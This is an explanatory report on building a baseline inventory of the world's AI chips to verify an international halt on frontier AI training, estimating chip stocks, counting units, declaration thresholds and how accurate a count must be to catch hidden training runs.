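# Counting the world's AI chips before a worldwide halt on frontier AI training

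## Why a worldwide halt starts with a count of chips

A worldwide halt on frontier AI training is a proposed international agreement under which no one would train AI models above an agreed size. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most people who propose a halt fear that developers will build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft one such treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and argue that it would also help against other dangers, including mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

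Governments that agreed to halt frontier AI training would want proof that the others were complying. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so most plans for checking a halt focus on the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the main reasons. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can measure and governments can restrict, while code and data are easy to copy and share. A single company, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

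Inspectors can watch only the chips they know about, so checking has to begin with a baseline inventory. This is the first agreed count of existing AI chips, listing their owners and locations, and inspectors would check later changes against it.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. All perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time.

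An AI model consists of numbers called weights, up to trillions in the largest models. Training sets their values. Chips pass text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that actually comes next, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. A training run is this process from start to finish. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages. Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at predicting text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

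Before the final training run that produces a released model, companies spend computing power on experiments at various scales. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the final run accounts for less than half of R&D compute spending. A ban on runs above a certain size would therefore still allow much of the research computing unless the limit were low.

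Inference means running a finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips calculate an answer to a user's question. The arithmetic is much the same as in training, so the hardware is too. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that most chips used to run AI can also train it. An operator who says a hall of chips only answers customers' questions may be telling the truth, but the type of chip doesn't prove it. A few firms, including Groq, sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient at pretraining, if they worked at all, though MIRI adds that a determined state might use them anyway.

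How a company divides its chips between training and inference is a business decision. The developer Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A count that left out chips because they were running inference on the day of the inspection would miss chips that could be training a model a week later.

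### Measuring runs and measuring chips

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The largest run in the key findings of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, is Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶. Larger runs may well have taken place since, but there is little public data on how much computing the newest closed models took.

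Chips differ widely in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, computes it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. Because the unit is based on rated peak speed, chips' actual relative performance can differ from it.

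It is also easy to mistake H100e for a number of physical chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) refers to "20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide". That figure matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents, so it is almost certainly an amount of computing power.

The two units together show how small a group of chips can matter. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At half that speed, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, it performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day:

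1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁹

If the agreed limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft agreement, one H100 would take about 11,700 days to reach it, and a thousand would take 12 days. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft would allow outside monitored buildings, would take two years. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so a thousand H100s would be one part in 20,000 of the total. Slow connections and breakdowns would lengthen a real run, and a higher limit would increase all these times in proportion.

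### One developer or everyone

Halting a single developer requires counting far fewer chips, only those that the company uses, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of rented chips in 2026, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's in 2025, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added since. Renting makes chips easier to count because it produces invoices and contracts. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e based on the electrical capacity that the company had disclosed, and at 1.64 million H100e based on press reports of its spending on cloud services. Both estimates have wide error ranges, but they agree well for figures produced without access to the company.

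A checker with access could do better. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses and the kind of work each one went to. The database is meant to show that the company has moved chips away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, the share of that research falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that the basic version of the scheme would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The scheme does not require anyone to know what chips the rest of the world has. Nor does an idea that Kaplan discusses and credits to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which laboratories would individually adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text.

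None of this applies to a worldwide halt, because most AI chips are elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is likely used to recommend videos and advertisements, run freely downloadable models, generate images or serve smaller developers. Someone checking OpenAI alone can ignore those chips unless OpenAI rents them. Under a worldwide halt, any of them could be used to break the rule, whatever they are used for now, and so could a cluster in a country that has never had a notable AI company.

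Scher and colleagues think an agreement among the leaders in AI would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would by their estimate hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses, and the second depends heavily on how many chips third countries have, which a count would establish. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer restricted at home can also rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

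A "large enough group" does not have to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training, in which separate sites train one model over a network, could let several clusters of about 5,000 chips complete a large run together. Companies concentrate their training in a few huge data centres because it is efficient, but a state that was cheating would have good reason to spread it out. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, most of which hold no AI chips anyway.

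### Three tasks, and why the count comes first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks, building on a grouping in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Task | Technical name | Solved when |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips that exist | Detect hidden capacity | All existing chips above the threshold are in monitored facilities |
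| Track new chips | Prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition | All new chips above the threshold go into monitored facilities |
| Watch how declared chips are used | Prevent escape from the control regime | No monitored facility violates the agreement |

The threshold here is the amount of computing power at which a violation becomes possible. The baseline inventory belongs to the first row. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the inventory when parties declare them on joining. Investigators then have to look for any chips the parties left out.

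Monitoring how chips are used depends on the inventory, because cameras, inspectors and power meters can be placed only at sites known to have chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if hidden facilities escape detection, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". According to Scher and Thiergart, governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and those chips are verifiably doing something else. Even perfect monitoring of declared chips meets only the second condition.

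Counting old chips and tracking new ones depend on each other. A registry at the factory could record every chip made after a certain day without an inventory, but it would miss the millions already sold. If inspectors later found an unregistered cluster, they could not tell whether it was old stock that no one had listed or new production that the registry had missed, so they would not know which part of the system had failed. Tracking also keeps the inventory from going out of date. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that pace, an inventory without tracking would cover only half of the world's computing power seven months after its completion. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if tracking works, the search for hidden chips is necessary only once, when the agreement begins.

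The search has no last resort, unlike the other tasks. If tracking new chips proved too hard, governments could stop production, because only a handful of factories can make them. If monitoring a data centre left doubts, someone could cut its power. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on both of these fallbacks. But nobody can switch off a machine without knowing where it is, and they expect the search to become unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

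The one serious argument that a halt might not need a count relies on chips with secure built-in controls. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would work only under a licence from an international regulator, which could govern them remotely without knowing their location. In 2024 they judged secure versions to be at least two years away, and new designs would take more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. Engineers could instead add a security processor to existing chips, but they would need physical access to each chip, so someone would have to find it first.

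### No official count exists

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of relevant chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, no one had tracked them centrally. There were only public estimates, many of them very uncertain. That still appears to be true in December 2026, and no government or international body seems to have published a worldwide count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things a verification system *could* track. In the United States, home to Nvidia, policymakers are still considering how to learn where exported chips end up. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite export controls. An intelligence agency may have a better count than the public, but a secret count is of little use in an agreement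 where each side has to convince the other.

The best public figures on the world's stock of AI chips come from Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes its data as the most complete public picture of that stock. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many they sell, so Epoch's researchers estimate the numbers from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and news coverage. The database covers five large designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon.

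Ownership is harder to establish than production, and location is harder still. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the large cloud companies and to a single group of firms based in China, whose figure excludes smuggled chips. It does not estimate which country the chips are in, since a company based in one country may build its data centres in another.

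## Which chips to include and what unit to count them in

An inventory needs a rule for which chips to include. Epoch AI's index of its hardware data, *AI chips*, lists over 180 accelerators, and companies release more every year. A treaty that named each chip model would soon be out of date. It is simpler to cover any chip above a certain speed and then estimate how much computing power each exemption would leave uncounted.

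### The six families that make up most of the stock

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs provide by far the largest share of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world had 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, together roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Both belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips from the previous generation, Hopper (the H100 and H200), outside China by October 2025. Those add about 20% of the world total. Nvidia also made slower versions for China to comply with US export rules, including the H20, of which analysts think it shipped about a million in 2024.

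Google's TPUs are harder to see in sales records because Google has kept nearly all of them in its own data centres, but they are far too numerous to omit. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips equal 2 million H100e, a tenth of the whole stock at the end of 2025.

Amazon reported in February 2026 that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so together they equal about 0.9 million H100e, or nearly 5% of the stock. By Epoch AI's figures, there may also be 200,000 to a million of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, which make up at most 1% of the stock.

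Exempting scientific computers would be a mistake, as AMD's Instinct line shows. AMD designed one Instinct model, the MI300A, more for scientific simulation than for AI, and supplied about 44,500 of them for El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. At 8-bit precision, an MI300A is about as fast as an H100. At half its peak speed, El Capitan would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six and a half hours.

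The Chinese chip families are small by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 totaled 710,000 H100e, about 3.5% of the stock. Cambricon, a Beijing designer, sold about 135,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in those years. Each is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so together they make up less than 0.2% of the stock. Still, no government negotiating with China would accept an inventory that left out the Chinese chips. Cambricon is also growing quickly, with a reported target of 500,000 chips for 2026.

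### Chips that are easy to leave out

Epoch AI does not track several other chip designers, and believes they together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on supply-chain data and partly on the judgement that people in the industry would be talking about any company that had reached AMD's scale. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 by specification, but probably fell short.

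A gap of under 10% is tolerable for market research but not for a halt, because 10% of 20 million H100e is 2 million, enough for 2,000 separate groups of 1,000. All these designers would therefore have to report.

An inventory should include lower-grade data-centre cards such as Nvidia's L40, released in early 2023. Epoch AI counts L40 sales as zero for lack of information, although one analyst forecast revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion from the card that year. At an assumed round price of $10,000 each, that would be 200,000 to 300,000 cards. Because Epoch AI works out Nvidia's sales from revenue, it also counts money spent on L40s as H100 sales, which inflates its H100 total. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) includes a comparison by Amazon's cloud division in which the L40S, a faster version of the L40, has about 70% of an H100's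 throughput in running models at a little over half the cost.

Leaving out old chips affects the count less. Epoch AI's figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest, so they miss the first year and a half of sales of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. If the stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, as Emberson found, all the chips in use at the end of 2021 came to roughly 170,000 H100e, under 1% of the stock four years later. Some of those chips have since broken down or been scrapped. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips of any age, which pushes its count too high. A declaration could cover every working chip regardless of when it was sold, although records for the oldest will be the poorest.

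Gaming GPUs are the strongest candidates for exemption. Close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from data centres, and gaming cards share the rest with professional graphics and car chips. Millions of households own a gaming card, so registering them all would be an enormous task for little gain. But a blanket exemption would leave a loophole for large collections of cards. The RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 3,000 of them would amount to about 1,000 H100e. They would make a poor training cluster, because gaming cards have little memory and no fast links to one another, but a state with nothing else might try. Exempting single cards while covering large collections would close most of this loophole.

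Chips sold only for inference can often train models too. Epoch AI classes Google's TPU v6e as optimised for inference, yet Google trained Gemini 2.0 on it. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists Cerebras as a supplier of inference to OpenAI, but Cerebras has also trained models on its own hardware. Groq's chips may be an exception, since MIRI doubts they would be of much use for pretraining. Even a chip that could only run inference would help with reinforcement learning, where a model writes many attempts at a problem and other chips then adjust its weights according to which attempts succeeded. Exempting inference chips would hide much of that work from inspectors.

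### Three ways of counting the same fleet

The simplest unit is the physical chip. An inspector can match a serial number on a circuit board to a line in a declaration or a factory's records, which is impossible with an amount of computing power. The parties would still have to define a chip. In late 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reported sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package separately. Customers would call the whole package a GPU, and they had received 3 million of those.

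H100e counts depend on the choice to measure chips by their 8-bit operations, which work on numbers stored in eight binary digits. Epoch AI chose that format because the major laboratories now use it widely for training and inference.

US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 therefore scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The October 2023 rules set their main threshold at 4,800.

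Suppose a company declares 1,000 each of the A100, the H100, the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and Trainium2. Their peak 8-bit speeds are about 624, 1,979, 4,500 and 1,300 trillion operations per second.

| 1,000 of each | Physical chips | H100e | Total processing performance (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,000 | 315 | 5.0 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,270 | 36.0 |
| Trainium2 | 1,000 | 660 | 10.4 |
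| Total | 4,000 | 4,245 | 67.2 |

The first two totals are close only by coincidence. The company would conceal a quarter of its chips by hiding either its A100s or its B200s, but the A100s provide 7% of its computing power and the B200s provide 53%. Counts in the two units also grow at different rates as chips improve. The number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

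The last two columns are the same measure on different scales. Dividing total processing performance by 15,832 gives H100e, because doubling the number of bits per operation roughly halves the number of operations these chips do per second. Some chips don't follow that pattern, and some specifications are unreliable. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses gives a score of 4,096, which is below the American threshold of 2023, while a published 16-bit speed gives 5,520, which is above it. Analysts at Bernstein put the score at 4,493. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so it could count as anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. Parties to a halt would have to agree on a table of conversion rates, and each would have a reason to argue for low figures for its own chips.

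It makes most sense to record physical chips by model and serial number, and to calculate the other totals from that list. If a conversion rate later proved wrong, the parties could correct it without another inspection. If they had recorded only H100-equivalents, they could not work out how many chips of each model there were.

### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed is the rate at which a chip could calculate if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait a lot, often for memory. To generate each word of an answer, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units may sit idle until the weights arrive. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but both count as 1 H100e because their arithmetic speed is the same. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, although its memory is faster than an H100's.

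Links between chips also matter, because a large model is spread over many chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results. Number format complicates things further, because Blackwell chips, unlike H100s, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about twice their 8-bit speed.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to account for such differences. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares hardware by its memory and the communication between chips as well as its arithmetic. The index models "agentic" work, in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps while keeping a lot of text in memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100, compared with 2.5 times by peak 8-bit speed. The index also gives Blackwell Ultra chips in linked groups of 72 about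 1.9 times the capacity per chip of those in groups of eight, so a chip's measured capacity depends partly on the machine it is in.

The factor of 25 comes from a model, but a measured result is close to it. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba) reports that the GB300 was 20 times faster than Hopper chips in a benchmark of how many AI agents a system can run at once. The difference is large enough to change estimates of the world's stock. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth with a rise of only 2.6 times in 8-bit computing power.

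H100e is still the better unit for a halt that limits training by FLOP. Peak speed sets a ceiling on the operations a chip can perform in a day, whatever its memory or links, and inspectors need to know that ceiling. Training in 4-bit numbers would raise it, so the rules would have to cover 4-bit training. The index matters more for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. There, a thousand GB300s might do the work of up to 25,000 H100s, but an inventory in H100e would list them as 2,500. Recording each chip's memory and the size of its linked group would let inspectors see the difference.

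### The smallest group that must be declared

Outside monitored facilities, the draft by Scher and colleagues caps any group of chips at 16 H100e, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025.

The number follows partly from the draft's training limits. A group of that size would need two years to reach the prohibited level, but only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a training run starts to need approval. Someone with an undeclared group could therefore skip the approval easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer. The drafters accept that risk because they would also ban research into better training methods. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, very few of whom own that much hardware.

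It also matters how small a group of chips anyone can find. The table lists the drafters' rough judgements alongside the maximum number of groups of each size that a stock of 20 million H100e could form.

| Size of group (H100e) | Most groups possible | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | Unclear |
| 100 | 200,000 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
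| 16 | 1,250,000 | Challenging |

The real numbers are much lower, because a few large companies hold most of the chips. There appears to be no public count of small holders, but if 1% of the stock sat in groups averaging 32 H100e, there would be 6,250 such groups, many of them in universities, hospitals and small companies. A threshold of 1,000 H100e would exempt them all, but a group that large could break the draft's limit in 12 days, so the threshold would suit only a halt with a much higher limit.

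Faster chips are making the same threshold stricter for ordinary owners. A standard server with eight H100s counts as 8 H100e, so an owner could keep two without declaring them. With eight B200s, a server counts as about 18 H100e, so even one is over the threshold. The hardware has also become cheaper for someone trying to stay under the threshold. Seven B200s count as just under 16 H100e and, at the $30,000 to $40,000 each that Huang quoted in 2024, cost $210,000 to $280,000, excluding the server.

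The drafters think the threshold might need to fall further, perhaps to 8 H100e. Because the threshold applies to connected groups of chips, they also worry that someone could assemble a cluster from loose chips, each too small to declare. The draft asks governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than 1 H100e, which would include the sale of a single B200. It does not require every such chip to be registered, because the drafters do not expect many to remain unaccounted for once the larger groups are in the inventory.

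## How accurate the count must be

No inventory will find every chip. The chips it misses do little harm if there are too few of them to complete a forbidden training run, so the tolerable error depends on how many chips such a run needs. A short formula gives the number:

chips needed = FLOP limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. Suppose it reaches 40% of that and runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the result is:

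10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290 chips

A limit ten times higher requires ten times as many chips.

### The limits that people have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) both set a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

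| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Share of a stock of 20 million | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.0014% | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.014% | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 0.14% | None of the four |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 1.4% | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

The count could miss no more than about one chip in 70,000 under the strictest limit, or one in 70 under the loosest. Today's public estimates are far less accurate than either limit requires, since the top of the range is often about twice the bottom.

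The 100 days and the 16-bit numbers are assumptions, and a cheater could choose differently. A government with a secret project might be willing to wait a year. It could also train in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of an H100. Under a limit stated only in FLOP, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The next table shows how these choices change the number of H100s. The 8-bit rows use 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues do.

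| Length and format of the run | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 16-bit | 960 | 9,600 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| 100 days, 16-bit | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 100 days, 8-bit | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| One year, 16-bit | 79 | 790 | 7,900 | 79,000 |
| One year, 8-bit | 32 | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |

Training time and number format together change the share of the chip stock a cheater would need by a factor of 30. The choice of limit matters more, because the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. A cheater who trained for a year with 8-bit numbers could reach even 10²⁷ FLOP with 0.16% of the stock.

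Two of the proposals also cap hardware speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre would ban anything above 10²⁰. Those caps equal the 16-bit peak of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, a hidden group of chips would therefore break the speed cap long before it broke the training limit. Inspectors enforcing that plan would have to look for groups of 10,000, which is 0.05% of the stock.

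Even a perfect inventory could not enforce one of the bans in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft limits post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP. But it also lets anyone keep sixteen H100s without monitoring, and those could reach that limit in about 73 days using 8-bit arithmetic.

### What frontier models take now

A limit on computing can halt frontier training only if frontier models need more than it allows. Outsiders had to guess how much computing Anthropic's models took until December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations. A group of 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Kaplan's figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited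 in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute, and considers a case in which Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would have needed about 87,000 H100s for 100 days. By the same formula, Grok 4 would have needed about 145,000 and DeepSeek-R1 only about 1,200.

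None of these runs would have broken a limit of 10²⁷, so the limit that tolerates the largest error in the count would not halt much. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both regulate smaller runs, from 10²⁵ upwards, without halting them. To stop work at today's frontier, an agreement would need a limit of 10²⁶ or lower, and therefore a count that misses at most about 0.14% of the stock.

In June 2026, Anthropic lowered the training compute threshold it recommends for ordinary regulation from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10²⁵. It had called the higher figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the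 company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### Better methods shrink the tolerable error

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at the limit they propose will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same dangers. Each reduction lowers the number of chips the inventory can safely miss.

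There is no agreed figure for how fast this happens. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much computing. Suppose, as an illustration, that the gain is threefold every year, and that a halt begins with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep out models of the same ability, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. The number of H100s needed for a 100-day run would fall like this:

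29,000 → 9,600 → 3,200 → 1,100 → 360

After four years, the count would need to be almost as accurate as Scher and colleagues' limit requires from the start. If a ban on research slowed the gain to 1.5-fold a year, the number after four years would be about 5,700. That is a big difference, so the accuracy needed depends partly on the rules for research. Such a ban may be hard to enforce, though. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on training methods, even if training runs do not grow much.

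Newer hardware can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit, while older chips are only twice as fast. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on Rubin can therefore use less than a quarter as many chips.

The search for old chips in the baseline inventory is supposed to happen once, but the number of hidden chips that governments can tolerate may fall over time. A group of 1,000 might be tolerable on the day the halt begins and dangerous three years later, even if nobody moves or adds a chip. Breakdowns would shrink the group, since a secret owner would struggle to replace failed chips, but relying on breakdowns seems unwise. It seems safer to design the first count for the limit that governments expect to need later.

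backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Nesov's reply was that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities take. Nobody knows that number, and Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for setting a low limit.

### Missing chips that cannot work together

The calculation so far has treated all missing chips as one group, which is the worst case. Suppose the inventory misses 1% of the stock, or 200,000 H100e. If a single government has them all in one place, it can reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 145 days. If they are instead split into 6,250 groups of 32, whose owners don't know of each other, each group would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 25 years to reach 10²⁵.

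A determined cheater could keep chips in small groups and connect them over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers someone who secretly collects thousands of GPUs in groups that are each below the reporting threshold. If inspectors found one group, the owner could deny doing anything forbidden. To prevent this, the draft agreement also limits connections between unmonitored groups to 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

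A rough calculation shows that a slow connection between groups of chips can add years to a training run. In the simplest way of dividing up a run, each group works on different text, and all groups then share their changes to the weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 1,600 gigabits. Sending that takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and about 27 minutes on an office line of one gigabit per second. If the run requires 100,000 exchanges, the groups would spend 74 days waiting on the faster connection and five years on the slower one.

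Newer methods let each group work alone for longer between exchanges. If the groups shared their changes only once every hundred steps, the five years would shrink to under three weeks. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because the model's attempts are text, which takes little bandwidth to send. Scattering chips therefore makes a forbidden run slower and more awkward, but not necessarily impossible.

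The risk from scattered chips depends on the limit set on training compute. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 18 groups of 16 H100s, and one company could rent 18 rooms to house them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,800 groups and one of 10²⁷ would take 18,000, and keeping that many sites secret, supplied and working would be a large undertaking. Negotiators can therefore mostly ignore scattered chips if they choose a high limit, but not if they choose 10²⁴ FLOP.

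The formula may also overstate the accuracy needed because it covers only the final run, while developers usually use more than half of their research computing for other work. A secret project starting from scratch might need two or three times as many chips, or the same chips for longer. But a project that copied a published method could skip many of the experiments, so this margin is also unreliable.

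### The smallest site that a search can find

Chips concentrated in one place are more dangerous but also easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection weakens below about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts of power, if nobody is trying to hide the site.

The main clue is cooling. A site of that size fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a far larger building, so it needs tall cooling towers or big water chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling units like those of many ordinary buildings.

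Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to look at each one. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power 100 H100e, and millions of other businesses draw about as much power.

Deliberate hiding makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think investigators could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The following table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

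| Size of hidden site (H100e) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

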